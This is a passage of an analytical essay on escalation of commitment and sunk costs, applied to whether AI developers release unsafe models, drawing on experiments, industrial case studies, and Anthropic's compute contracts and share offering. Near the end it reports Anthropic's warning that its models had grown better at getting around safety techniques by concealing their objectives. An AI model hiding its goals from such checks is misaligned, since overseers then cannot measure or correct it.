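| Loss framing | Stopping makes a loss certain, while continuing offers a chance to avoid it | Leaders have already accepted the training cost as lost |
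| Aversion to waste | Stopping leaves something paid for unused | The company finds another use for the model |
| Completion | Little work remains, whatever the cost so far | Tests show that months of repairs remain |

Loss framing comes from prospect theory, an account of risky choice that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and each extra dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. Richard Thaler used the theory to explain why having paid for a ticket might lead someone to go to a game in a blizzard.

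Suppose a loss of *x* dollars feels like −√*x*. A man who won his ticket would get 4 units of pleasure from the match, but sitting in the snow is as bad as losing $16, which feels like −4, so he is indifferent between going and staying at home. His friend paid $9 for a ticket. If the friend stays at home, he feels the $9 loss as −3. If he goes, he gets the same 4 units of pleasure but combines the ticket and the snow into one $25 loss, which feels like −5. His total is −1, which is better than −3, so he goes. Because he has already lost $9, the snow adds only 2 units of loss instead of 4.

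Prospect theory also holds that people give certain losses extra weight. Shelving a $500 million model makes the loss certain, while releasing it might earn far more than that or end in disaster. A leader who sees the choice this way may gamble on release for a chance to avoid the loss, but one who treats the $500 million as already gone would judge the same gamble more soberly.

Arkes and Blumer favored the explanation that people want to avoid waste, and some of their evidence is hard to account for otherwise. In one story, a student has bought two identical TV dinners, one for $3 on sale and one for $5 at the normal price. A guest cancels after both are cooked, and the student can only eat one. About three quarters of participants (66 of 89) had no preference, but 21 chose the $5 dinner and only 2 chose the $3 one. Throwing away the more expensive dinner seems more wasteful, even though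 neither choice offers a chance to win back money and there is no project to complete or failed strategy to defend.

The same motive can make people spend too little. Participants imagined owning a printing company and having just spent $200,000 on either delivery trucks or a new press. A bankrupt competitor then offered to sell them a press 50% faster than their current one for $10,000. Of those who had bought trucks, 77% accepted, but only 53% of those who had bought a press did. Some of the press buyers who declined explained that they already had a good new press. An AI company could make a similar mistake by refusing to train a safer replacement because doing so would make the existing model look like a waste of money.

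More recently, *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* repeated three of Arkes's later studies and reproduced the results of two. In one of these two, participants rated minimising waste as the most important reason for their choice. This gives the waste explanation some support beyond the original experiments, at least in imagined situations.

The evidence on self-justification is more mixed. When Arkes and Blumer told the plane story about a company called Acme instead of asking students to imagine running the company, the share who would finish the plane fell from 85% to 64%. Personal involvement seems to matter, but most people still wanted to continue a project that was not theirs. Results for the free ski trip were almost the same as for the one people had paid for. Arkes and Blumer could draw no firm conclusion about personal involvement.

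Replacing the decision-maker at an AI company might therefore remove only some of the pressure, because the new executive would still see an expensive, unused and almost finished model. Several mechanisms may also operate at once, which makes them hard to tell apart.

A large meta-analysis by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues (2012) treated escalation as having many causes and grouped them into features of the project, the decision-maker's psychology, social pressures and the structure of the organisation. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* points out that the causes include concern for one's image, conflicts of interest and lack of information, and that not all of them are errors that greater awareness would correct. Evidence from a meta-analysis that people escalate more in certain conditions doesn't show that each case of escalation was irrational.

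### Real money and experience

Most of the experiments so far asked people to imagine large investments. Daniel Friedman and colleagues (2007) instead had people play a computer game for money. Players dug for treasure on an island and had to decide when to sail to another. If sunk costs influenced them, they would stay longer on islands that had cost more to reach. The researchers tried nine variations, including different ways of showing the costs and the value of the treasure, but found only a small, erratic effect.

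Białek and colleagues cite a study by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020), which gave the same people both hypothetical stories and a task with actual choices. The stories produced the usual sunk-cost effect, but in the task people became less willing to continue after investing more. People's answers to hypothetical stories may therefore be a poor guide to how they would act. But Białek and colleagues also cite a successful replication of the sunk-cost effect from 2021, so these failures don't show that the effect isn't real.

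People can also stop too early. Heath (1995) argued that they set mental budgets for particular purposes and tend to quit when the budget runs out, even if further spending would pay for itself. On this account, escalation is most likely when people have set no budget or can't easily track what they have spent. AI developers may find spending hard to track if they pool computing across projects, as Anthropic does. However, a team that has used up its budget for safety repairs might refuse to fund another that would have worked.

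Experienced people may also become less willing to continue when past spending has produced bad results. Garland, Sandefur and Rogers (1990) asked petroleum geologists whether to keep drilling after a series of dry wells. The more wells had come up dry, the less willing the geologists were to drill another, even though each dry well added to the sunk cost. They treated each failure as evidence about the oil field.

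*Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* argues that the effect tends to weaken when people can learn from their choices. But executives at an AI company make only a few major release decisions a year, and the harm from a mistake may not appear until long afterwards and may never be traced to the model. They therefore get much less practice than participants in the treasure-digging computer game. They also face stronger commercial pressure to decide well, so it isn't obvious which of these experiments most resembles their situation.

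Training in economics does not seem to protect people much from the sunk-cost fallacy. Arkes and Blumer gave the ski question to economics students who had recently learned about sunk costs in class, and 20 of 61 chose the more expensive trip, almost the same share as among psychology students with no economics training. Białek and colleagues found no link between escalation and people's skill with numbers or their tendency to check an intuitive answer, though their participants escalated so little that a link would have been hard to detect. Leaders of AI companies therefore can't assume that intelligence or familiarity with the fallacy makes them immune.

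Professional basketball provides evidence from experienced decision-makers with large sums at stake. American teams take turns to choose new players in a draft, and an early pick costs a team more than a late one. Barry Staw and Ha Hoang (1995) found that players picked earlier in the draft got more playing time in later seasons and had longer careers, even after allowing for measures such as performance, injury and position. They interpreted this as a sunk-cost effect.

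But an early pick also reflects what scouts saw in a player. If his statistics do not capture all of his ability, a coach may have good reason to keep playing him. Daniel Leeds, Michael Leeds and Akira Motomura (2015) tried to address this by comparing players on either side of cut-offs in the draft, such as the end of the first round. Players just before and after a cut-off should be similar in ability, while the team's commitment to them can differ sharply. They found no sign that teams gave more playing time to players on the more expensive side. This comparison separates cost from talent better, although it can only detect an effect near the cut-offs. The famous basketball result is therefore weak support for the idea that organisations honour sunk costs.

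Other field evidence gives more support for a sunk-cost effect. Białek and colleagues cite doctors who continued an unsuccessful treatment although they would not have started it for another patient with identical symptoms. Comparing those two decisions is close to the ideal test for bias. The paper also cites penny auctions, where everyone pays for their bids but only the highest bidder gets the product, as a real market in which people commit the sunk-cost fallacy.

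In most of these studies, people who continue mainly hurt themselves. Ethan Meyers and colleagues (2019), in *Wronging Past Rights*, asked about harm to others. People were more willing to continue a harmful and pointless action, and judged it more acceptable, when someone had already invested in it. The cases were hypothetical, but they are closer to the release of an unsafe model than a story about a wasted ticket is, because the investment seemed to change people's moral judgement as well as their view of the costs.

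### Language models as decision-makers

An AI model might also show escalation if a company asked it to help decide. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) adapted Staw's task for o4-mini, a language model that OpenAI released in April 2025, and ran 6,500 trials across four studies.

When the model decided alone, it did the opposite of Staw's students. It gave an average of $4.65 million of the new $20 million to a failed division it had chosen itself, and $5.18 million to one that someone else had chosen. After success, both averages were above $14 million. In another study, the model advised a vice-president who wanted to reinvest in a failing division, and it supported him in none of 500 trials. That study's other results are hard to interpret because the paper describes its measure sometimes as support for his plan and sometimes as support for escalation.

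In 500 conversations, two copies of the model exchanged three rounds of messages about what to do after a failed investment. They escalated in 99.2% of trials when they decided together as peers, compared with 46.2% when one was in charge and the other only gave advice.

The difference suggests that giving two copies of a model equal authority won't necessarily lead them to correct each other. But every conversation followed a failure the model was responsible for, with no trials of a successful investment or an inherited decision for comparison, so the study can't show that past failure or responsibility caused the behaviour. Readers also can't compare the 99.2% directly with the decisions the model made alone, because the earlier study reported average sums of money instead of a rate of escalation.

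The reported statistics also contain errors. The paper gives the average share of money going to consumer products as 0.462 in one group and 0.992 in the other, but 0.487 overall. Because the groups are almost equal in size, the overall average should be about 0.73. The group figures are identical to the escalation rates, so they may have been copied into the wrong column. The raw escalation counts, 115 of 249 and 249 of 251, still show a large difference between the groups, but the errors are a reason to want a replication before relying on the result.

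In the last study, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for more than 20 years. He was going through a divorce, had a child's tuition to pay and feared for his job. On average, the model gave his division 69% of a $50 million budget. Barkett and colleagues describe this as escalation, but his share options were also tied to the division, so he had a financial reason to favour it. No version of the story removed only the options, so the study can't separate bias from self-interest. It also had no neutral version, and the researchers instead assumed that an unbiased executive would split the money evenly.

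Running a model 6,500 times shows precisely how it responds to particular prompts, but it is not like testing 6,500 people. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that other models may behave differently. The model may also have learned about Staw's experiment from its training data and recognised the version in which it decided alone, which would make its good judgement there less impressive. These results give a developer reason to test its own systems before relying on a group of AI agents to review a release, but they are not evidence about how the developer's executives or board would decide.

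## How do organisations come to continue or launch what they should have stopped?

Most of the people in these experiments decided alone and in one sitting, whereas a company decides over months or years. By the time bad news arrives, contracts, careers and other projects may depend on going ahead. Barry Staw, who ran the 1976 investment experiment, and Jerry Ross later studied how this happens in two large projects, a world's fair and a nuclear power plant.

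In their account, the reasons for continuing change as a project ages. People start it because they expect it to pay. When results disappoint, psychological causes matter more, such as the leaders' wish to prove their decision right. Social causes follow, because the leaders have made public promises and would lose face by stopping. Eventually staff, suppliers and political allies depend on the project, and it can continue even after its founders have lost faith in it.

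### Expo 86 and Shoreham

In 1978, when British Columbia's government planned a world's fair for Vancouver, it expected to lose $6 million (Canadian). By 1985 it expected to lose more than $300 million but still went ahead. Ross and Staw's *Expo 86* (1986) treats the fair as a prototype of escalation outside the laboratory. Other plans had also become tied to the fair. According to The Georgia Straight's *Is gridlock the real Expo 86 legacy for Metro Vancouver?* (2016), its transport theme influenced the province's decision to build SkyTrain, a costly urban railway that opened four months before the fair.

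However, it isn't clear that holding the fair was a mistake. The Los Angeles Times' *Expo '86* (1986) put the likely deficit at about $230 million, presumably in US dollars, which would be close to the previous year's Canadian forecast. The paper also reported that the premier, William Bennett, had an unspoken aim of reviving support for his party while unemployment exceeded 12%. The party won a provincial election nine days after the fair closed. Thirty years later, the Georgia Straight described the fair as a great success that drew huge crowds. Bennett may have been escalating, or he may have thought a popular fair was worth $300 million of public money.

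*Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* raises the same doubt about Concorde, the supersonic airliner after which the sunk-cost fallacy is sometimes named. The British government privately regarded the aircraft as a commercial disaster, but political and legal obstacles kept Britain and France from pulling out. A project can be a bad investment for a country and still benefit the politicians and officials who keep it going. They then persist because of their incentives, though it may look like a sunk-cost error from outside.

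The Shoreham nuclear power plant is a closer parallel to a finished AI model. The Long Island Lighting Company announced the plant in 1966 at an estimated cost of $75 million and abandoned it in 1989 after spending more than $5 billion. Ross and Staw (1993), in *Organizational Escalation and Exit*, used the case to move from escalation by individuals to escalation by organisations. They added causes from outside the company, since the nuclear industry and the federal government also wanted the plant to open.

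By the mid-1980s the company had essentially finished the plant and was testing it at low power. But after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, federal regulators required emergency plans for the area around a reactor. Suffolk County decided in 1983 that it could not evacuate people safely, and neither the county nor the state would take part in a plan.

The company had a strong financial reason to keep trying to open Shoreham. American utilities can usually charge customers for the cost of a running plant, but they have a weaker claim for an abandoned one. Opening Shoreham might have recovered billions of dollars the company would otherwise have lost, so by the strict definition much of that money was not yet sunk. The stalemate ended when New York State agreed to take over the plant for $1 and let the company raise its prices. Customers paid for much of the loss, and the plant never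 went into commercial operation.

Two case studies can show how organisations become trapped but not how often, because researchers chose them for their spectacular overruns. Dustin Sleesman, Anna Lennard, Gerry McNamara and Donald Conlon reviewed a much wider range of research in 2018, including studies of entrepreneurs, government agencies and climbers on Mount Everest. In his summary for the University of Delaware, Sleesman highlighted a factor he called "positivity", which appeared consistently across these settings.

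One of his examples is an English hospital that continued unsafe practices for more than a decade. The description fits the Bristol Royal Infirmary, which Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe wrote about in 2003. Its children's heart unit kept performing surgery despite death rates well above those of comparable hospitals, and staff attributed the deaths to unusually difficult cases. The harm fell on patients, who had no part in the decision to continue.

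### New products

Companies often review a new product at several points before launch, and each review is a chance to cancel it. Schmidt (1996), in *Escalation of Commitment in the New Product Development Process*, observed that companies often let projects continue even when the forecasts are ominous.

In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (1997), William Boulding, Ruskin Morgan and Richard Staelin tested whether senior executives would keep a new product on the market after it had done badly. Depending on the version of the task, between 45% and 100% of them kept it, while all 20 academic experts who saw the same financial information chose to stop. In the control condition, 14 of 41 executives also kept the product, so not every decision to continue reflects escalation. Some executives may have read the case differently from the academics.

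The study also tested five ways of reducing the bias. Giving executives better information did little, and so did asking them to write their own stopping rule at launch. A rule set by someone else worked better, and bringing in a new decision-maker worked slightly better still. Even with a new decision-maker, commitment stayed above the baseline.

Innovative products may be especially hard to stop. In *Are Really New Product Development Projects Harder to Shut Down?* (1998), Schmidt and Calantone found that such projects attract more commitment even when they are failing, and suggested that the excitement around them makes managers more reluctant to give up. In another experiment, published in 2002, they found that managers who had started a project were more committed to it, and more likely to keep funding it, than managers who had taken it over. Others have struggled to reproduce this personal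 responsibility effect with Staw's task.

Later work suggests that the decision-maker's early optimism may matter more than responsibility. Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006), in *Stuck in the Past*, gave 142 business students and mid-level managers a case in which a fictional company could spend $2.5 million on machinery to launch an improved truck valve. In the scenario, some participants made the launch decision themselves, expected success to speed up their careers and then ran the product. Others gave their boss an anonymous forecast and spent the next two years on a different project.

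All participants then learned that a production fault that nobody could correct had kept the valve's market share low. An analyst's forecast put the value of continuing well below the cash that the company was certain to get by withdrawing the valve and selling the equipment. Participants could therefore compare the future value of both options directly, which avoids the problem with the radar-proof plane. The researchers excluded 12 people who had opposed the launch or seemed likely to. Among the remaining 130 people, 68 (52%) chose to continue.

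Participants who had thought more highly of the valve before launch rated the same disappointing market share more favourably. Participants also tended to give a factor less weight when the news about it was bad and more when it was good, even though the analyst had said that market share accounted for 70% of the valve's prospects and nothing in the second report changed that.

Biyalogorsky and colleagues concluded that managers can escalate without having made the original decision, and their results support this. But the results do not warrant their doubts about self-justification as a cause. Responsibility for the launch multiplied the odds of continuing by about 2.3 before they controlled for people's beliefs about the valve and by about 2.2 afterwards. The second figure was not statistically significant, but it was close to the first, and a larger study might well have found an effect.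 It is safer to conclude that early optimism distorts judgement and that responsibility may do so too.

Not all research on new products finds escalation. In *Escalation Bias*, Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993) ran seven comparisons on advertising and product-design decisions with 365 people. They tested whether people favour further investment in projects that are doing badly over ones that are doing well, and found little sign of it. This test could miss some escalation, since a manager could put too much into a failing product and still put more into a successful one.

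Companies also stop most new products before they reach the market, according to *New product success factors*, a study of 250 projects. Its sample included only 47 such products, alongside 123 successes and 80 failed launches, so it can't show how many of the failures should have been stopped. But studies that look only at failed launches leave out the cases where reviews worked.

### Drug companies with one candidate

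*When it comes to decisions, breaking up is hard to do* (Sleesman, 2018) advises people to weigh continuing against a specific alternative, instead of asking only whether to quit. Some companies have no good alternative. *Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) studied what happens to these companies, using data on 235 cancer drugs that entered human trials between 1990 and 2002.

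A drug usually goes through three phases of trials. Phase I is small and mainly tests safety, Phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase III tests it on far more patients at much greater cost. Guedj and Scharfstein compared mature companies, which had drugs on the market and others in development, with early-stage companies, which typically had one or two drugs in development and none on the market. They expected managers of early-stage companies to push weak drugs into Phase II, because stopping might end the company or make the managers' expertise useless.

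Their model resembles the release rule in the valve case, with one extra term. A company acting for its shareholders should run the trial when *pX* − *I* is at least *A*, where *p* is the chance of success, *X* the value of success, *I* the cost of the trial and *A* what the drug is worth if the company drops it. The managers add *b*, their private benefit from continuing the project, to the left side. Suppose success is worth $200 million, the trial costs $24 million and the company could sell the abandoned drug for $6 million. Shareholders would want at least a 15% chance of success. Managers who value keeping the project at $10 million would accept 10%, so they would also advance the drugs in between, which are more likely to fail than any the shareholders would choose.

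| | Mature companies | Early-stage companies |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs moved from Phase I to Phase II within two years | 63 of 139 (45%) | 59 of 96 (61%) |
| Average share of Phase II patients whose tumours shrank | 12% | 6% |
| Of drugs that reached Phase II within two years, share moved to Phase III within three more | 35% | 14% |
| Of the same drugs, share that regulators approved | 29% | 9% |

Early-stage companies advanced a larger share of their drugs than mature companies did, and those drugs did worse. The pattern was strongest among early-stage companies with at least $30 million in cash, which advanced 76% of their drugs to Phase II. Only one of those 31 drugs went on to Phase III. Early-stage companies with less cash advanced about half, not far above the rate at mature companies. They would have needed outside investors to pay for the next trial, and investors have no reason to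 share the managers' attachment to their drugs.

Guedj and Scharfstein found evidence that early-stage companies were not just taking bigger risks for bigger rewards. These companies' drugs were not much more novel than those of mature companies, and the few that reached the market earned less, averaging $108 million in the third year after launch compared with $204 million for mature companies' drugs.

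Money may explain some of the difference at Phase III. The average Phase III trial cost about $86 million, so a company with $30 million could not have paid for one alone. The companies may also have started with different drugs. *A Breath of Fresh Air?*, which covers more than 3,000 drug projects, stresses that companies choose compounds for trials based on commercial prospects as well as scientific promise. Guedj and Scharfstein allowed for each drug's Phase I results, but a mature company may have dropped a weak candidate because of other things it knew.

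The study can't separate bias from self-interest either, and notes that *b* could represent excessive optimism as easily as concern for a job. The amount already spent doesn't obviously explain the difference between the two kinds of company, because both had paid for a Phase I trial, although its cost was a larger share of a small company's money. The clearest distinction between them is whether the people deciding had something else to work on.

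A company with other products is not always selective about which projects it continues. In his doctoral thesis, *The effects of integration and organization on investment decisions and performance* (2005), Guedj examined 4,057 drug candidates at 40 large companies. The companies were more likely to continue candidates developed under contract with a smaller partner than their own candidates, and the partnered candidates succeeded less often. He suggests that the contracts were too rigid for companies to adapt when circumstances changed. If so, a company can continue a poor project even when none of its managers is attached to it.

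### Challenger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA against launching Challenger the next morning. The forecast was much colder than for any earlier launch, and the engineers feared the rubber seals in the boosters would fail. NASA managers challenged the advice, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then talked in private and withdrew the objection. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

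The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident criticised the pressure created by NASA's ambitious flight schedule. Thiokol engineers testified that they normally had to show that a launch was safe, but on the night before this one they felt they had to prove that it was unsafe.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how NASA came to accept hot-gas damage to the seals on earlier flights. Each time, engineers and managers reviewed the damage under NASA's procedures and accepted the risk, and each safe return made the next case look more normal. She called this the normalisation of deviance, and disputed the popular view that managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. On the night before the launch, managers followed the accepted rules, which required engineering data, and the engineers' data on cold weather were incomplete.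 In her account, schedule pressure affected decisions mainly over the years, by shaping what everyone at NASA regarded as an acceptable risk.

In this account, nobody needs to be defending a past decision or hiding a danger. Checking managers' motives would therefore have missed the problem, and so would auditing whether they followed the procedure.

### How well do these findings fit AI release?

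The valve had won a smaller share of its market than expected, and many of the cancer drugs didn't work. An AI model that fails a safety test, by contrast, may still be on course to earn more than anything its developer has sold before. In Ross and Staw's account, other causes of escalation take over as a project's financial prospects worsen. Such a model's prospects may never worsen, so a chief executive can want to release it without feeling any need to save face or justify the cost of training. Loss framing also has less force when release is likely to make a profit than when it offers only a slim chance of breaking even.

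Expo 86 and Shoreham needed more money each year, which gave somebody a regular chance to refuse. Releasing a trained model costs relatively little and brings money in, so a shortage of cash would probably make an AI developer keener to release. By contrast, a shortage made companies developing cancer drugs more selective. That finding applies better to the decision to start training, because a developer with plenty of cash can begin an expensive run without persuading new investors.

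A lack of alternatives should matter for AI as well. Managers of a start-up with one model, like those of a company with one drug, may prefer a risky release to closing down. A large developer has other models to sell, but they may share a base model and safety methods, so a flaw in one can delay several. Having many products also removes only the attachment to a particular product. Mature drug companies dropped candidates that were unlikely to be profitable, but that gives little reason to expect them to drop a drug that sells well and harms people.

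The painkiller Vioxx is a closer parallel in this respect. Merck, a large company with many other drugs, launched it in 1999. A trial published the following year found more heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx than among those taking an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart. It kept selling Vioxx until 2004, when a placebo-controlled trial also found a higher risk. Merck had billions of dollars a year at stake, so the case can't show whether optimism or revenue shaped its interpretation of the first trial. But it does show that a company can find a reassuring explanation for bad safety results while its product is selling well.

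This kind of optimistic reading is the finding most likely to carry over to AI, because it concerns how people interpret bad news, whether about sales or safety. The best evidence for it, though, comes from one experiment, mostly with business students. AI developers may have more room for such readings than the participants had. An analyst had told the participants what each option was worth, whereas nobody can reliably quantify the harm that a new model might do. An executive who expected the model to be safe could decide that a failed test was badly designed or measured something unimportant.

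Developers don't always explain away worrying results. OpenAI could have attributed Astra's perfect score on a public hacking test to its training data, but it built a new test instead. OpenAI then judged for itself that its safeguards were good enough for release. A drug company can't make the equivalent decision alone, because regulators must approve a drug before it goes on sale.

Who bears the harm also affects how soon anyone corrects a mistake. The owners of a failing product eventually run out of money or patience. At Bristol and NASA, the harm fell first on patients and astronauts, and the organisations could regard their results as normal for years. Vaughan's account may fit AI particularly well for this reason. If a developer releases several models with the same weakness and sees no disaster, it may come to treat that weakness as acceptable, although a later and more capable model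 could do much more damage with it. Shoreham stopped partly because the people at risk had a local government with the power to obstruct it, whereas the people an AI model might harm can be anywhere and may not know they are at risk.

Model releases also move faster than the projects Ross and Staw studied. Expo 86 took eight years from plan to opening, and the struggle over Shoreham lasted 23 years. Frontier models replace one another within months, so suppliers and political allies have little time to become committed to any one of them. But they can become committed to the company's whole programme of building models, as can its staff and investors. Ross and Staw's account therefore fits that programme better than it fits a single release. A developer might find it very hard to stop building the next model, even if it could fairly easily hold back one model for six weeks.

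## Do investors and compute contracts push towards release?

Investors and computing suppliers give a developer reasons to release models, but they put less pressure on any single release than one might expect from the sums involved. Anthropic has committed to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing over the coming decade, and it will owe most of that whether or not it releases its next model. To pay, it must keep its revenue growing, and most of its revenue comes from recent models, so the pressure from investors and suppliers is mainly to keep releasing new ones. The pressure on a particular release is greatest when a developer is short of cash or about to sell shares.

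### Bills that have not arrived yet

A contract to pay for computing over the next ten years is not a sunk cost, because the company still has to pay it. Executives are right to plan for those payments, but the payments should affect a release decision only if the decision changes how easily the company can make them.

Suppose a developer must pay $10 billion for computing next year. It has $4 billion in the bank and expects its existing models to bring in $8 billion after other expenses. Releasing a new model would add $3 billion. If the developer withholds the model, it has $12 billion and can pay the bill with $2 billion to spare. It gives up the $3 billion, but the computing bill is the same either way, so the bill adds no further reason to release.

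Now suppose the existing models bring in only $5 billion. Without the new model, the company has $9 billion and is $1 billion short. If a loan to cover the gap costs $300 million, withholding the model costs the company that much on top of the lost sales. An executive who said "we have to release, we owe $10 billion" would be overstating the effect of the bill more than thirtyfold. But if nobody would lend to the company, withholding the model could bankrupt it, and his argument would have merit.

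Anthropic can't get out of most of its large contracts. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explained that if Anthropic spends less with Amazon than it agreed to, it must pay the difference. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters story based on a confidential September draft of Anthropic's S-1, described similar terms with other suppliers. The figure for SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, comes from the public S-1, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

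| Supplier | What Anthropic agreed to spend | How it can get out |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | At least $110 billion from May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Google | At least $111.1 billion from April 2026 to July 2033 | It must pay for any shortfall |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion from November 2026 to May 2033 | Only if Microsoft seriously breaches the contract |
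| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in equipment leases | Largely only if one side defaults |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Largely on 90 days' notice, under the terms in the September draft |

The SpaceXAI deal is the most flexible of these. Willison (2026) quoted SpaceX's share-offering document, which described payments of $1.25 billion a month and a right for either side to leave on 90 days' notice. By October, Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once it had all the capacity, probably from December. If the enlarged deal has the same notice period, Anthropic is committed to only about three months of payments at a time, or $9.3 billion. But SpaceX, which also builds competing models, could leave on the same notice.

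Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from about $400 billion to about $800 billion because they count different things. The draft that Reuters saw put planned spending at $518 billion or more, about 80% of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. The first four rows of the table add up to $413.7 billion, almost exactly that share. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, MarketWatch's larger estimate of $807 billion combines firm commitments with possible spending on various terms. That estimate is therefore closer to the most Anthropic might spend than to what it is obliged to pay. Anthropic blacked out its own total in the public filing.

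Anthropic could delay its next model by weeks or months and still meet these payments. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and its share offering in November raised $93.5 billion before fees. Tom's Hardware estimated that Anthropic's five largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers had delivered everything. Its cash and the offering proceeds would cover about two years of that, ignoring other spending and revenue from customers.

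The position looks different over several years. Anthropic's revenue from July to September 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi, or about $67 billion a year at that pace, well short of $103 billion. The company also buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it is paying for computers to run models it has not trained yet. It will owe the money even if sales don't grow as planned. It warned investors that its margins may shrink as new hardware arrives before the revenue to support it.

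Amazon's financing has a similar effect. Mint reported that Amazon will lend Anthropic up to $15 billion, in instalments of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of computing capacity. Anthropic could lose an instalment if it added capacity more slowly, but withholding a model would not in itself cause that.

### What investors are paying for

In late November 2026, investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, roughly 40 times its sales over the previous 12 months, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. Suppose investors would pay only 8 times sales for a mature software company. Anthropic's revenue would then have to grow fivefold just to justify the current price, with no gain for shareholders in the meantime. Investors are paying mostly for future growth, much of it from models that don't exist yet.

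Anthropic's sales also depend heavily on new models. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reported that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of the last quarter's revenue. If Anthropic released nothing for six months, it would lose less than 80% of its revenue because many customers would keep using the older models, but it would probably have to charge less for them. Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus models by 20% in September, after OpenAI made a fivefold cut in July. Freely downloadable models were also only about four months behind the best commercial ones.

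Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 suggests what can happen when customers prefer a rival's models. Its quarterly growth fell from 145% to 45%. thezvi attributed this partly to customers' dislike of several Claude models and the strength of OpenAI's Astra, though he noted claims that demand is seasonal. Yeni Şafak reported that Anthropic's valuation fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion in late October. Investors had other worries then, including falling prices and the cost of computing, but slower growth is an obvious reason to pay less for a company valued at 40 times its sales.

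If all of Anthropic's future profits arrived six weeks late, nothing else changed, and investors discounted future money by 10% a year, the company would be worth about 1% less. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, that is a loss of about $16 billion, or about 30 times the sunk cost of a $500 million training run. The loss would be larger if customers left for good during the delay. An executive who releases a model to avoid this loss is responding to an ordinary incentive.

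A high valuation can also be a reason for caution, because a disaster could destroy more value. If a release would add $20 billion to the value of a $1.5 trillion company but had a 2% chance of ruining it, the expected loss from ruin would be $30 billion. That exceeds the gain, so shareholders should want the company not to release. This incentive protects the public only from harms that would also hurt the company badly. It also requires shareholders to believe the 2% estimate, and the company has better information about the risk than they do.

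Buying shares gives investors no right to any particular revenue, and after the initial sale they mostly trade with each other. A falling share price hurts the company indirectly, because it must sell a larger stake to raise the same sum and its shares become less useful for paying staff. The people who make the decisions also lose money. The Straits Times reported that some employees and insiders could sell part of their holdings from the first day of trading and more around earnings announcements. They would therefore gain from a strong quarter just before those dates, which a successful launch could help produce. There is no public evidence that this has affected a release.

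The share price might also create psychological pressure. Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83, and anyone can see whether they now trade above or below that price. Prospect theory suggests that leaders who treat $83 as the starting point might take more risks to get back to it if the price falls below. That would be closer to escalation than to ordinary commercial calculation, but nobody has tested it on the leaders of an AI company.

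Bad news can do more damage when a company is about to sell a large block of shares, because it can lower what the company receives for all of them. Amodei was closing a funding round when the warning about Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached him, and he still delayed the launch. In October 2026, Anthropic was about to ask the public for more money than any company had raised in a first share sale. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reported that the company nevertheless disclosed its training delay in the S-1. Anthropic may have had little choice about the disclosure, since companies must tell investors about important facts, but it could have avoided the delay by starting the run. The offering still broke the record after the delay was disclosed.

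OpenAI has no public share price to defend. It filed confidentially for a listing but does not plan to go public before 2027, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut*. Yeni Şafak reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called listing in 2026 "ill-advised" and that the company wanted to see how investors received other companies first. The delay removed one deadline by which OpenAI might have wanted an impressive new model. But it also means OpenAI must keep raising money privately, reportedly at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and must persuade investors in each round that it will keep growing.

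Two reports about OpenAI's revenue in late 2026 could both be right, though they seem to conflict. One in September, based on unnamed sources, put its annual run rate near $70 billion, while one in December said it had missed its revenue targets. A run rate is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12, so $70 billion means about $5.8 billion a month. If a company's monthly revenue climbed steadily from $2 billion in January to $5.8 billion in September, it would have taken in only about $35 billion by then. It could be growing very fast and still miss its target for the year, especially if it had set the target when it expected to release more models.

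Withholding a model can therefore cause a company to miss a target, and the prospect of missing it can push the company to release. If the forecast assumes an October launch, the shortfall from withholding the model looks like a failure by the sales team. A company could avoid this by also forecasting its revenue without the launch, so that investors know from the start how much withholding the model would cost.

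### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Anthropic warned investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well-aligned they are "may decline as a result" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The models also write a growing share of Anthropic's code and do more of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work that is supposed to detect misalignment.

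If tests become less reliable as models become more valuable, executives will have more freedom to interpret results as they wish just when they have more money at stake. In the valve experiment, early optimism influenced how people interpreted bad news even though the figures were clear. It would have more influence on how executives interpret safety results that the company itself considers hard to interpret.

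Anthropic also warned that the insurance industry as a whole might not be able to cover a catastrophe caused by AI. Insurers can restrain a company by charging more to cover risky behaviour or by refusing to cover it. Without enough insurance, shareholders can lose what they invested, but victims bear any damage beyond what the company can pay.

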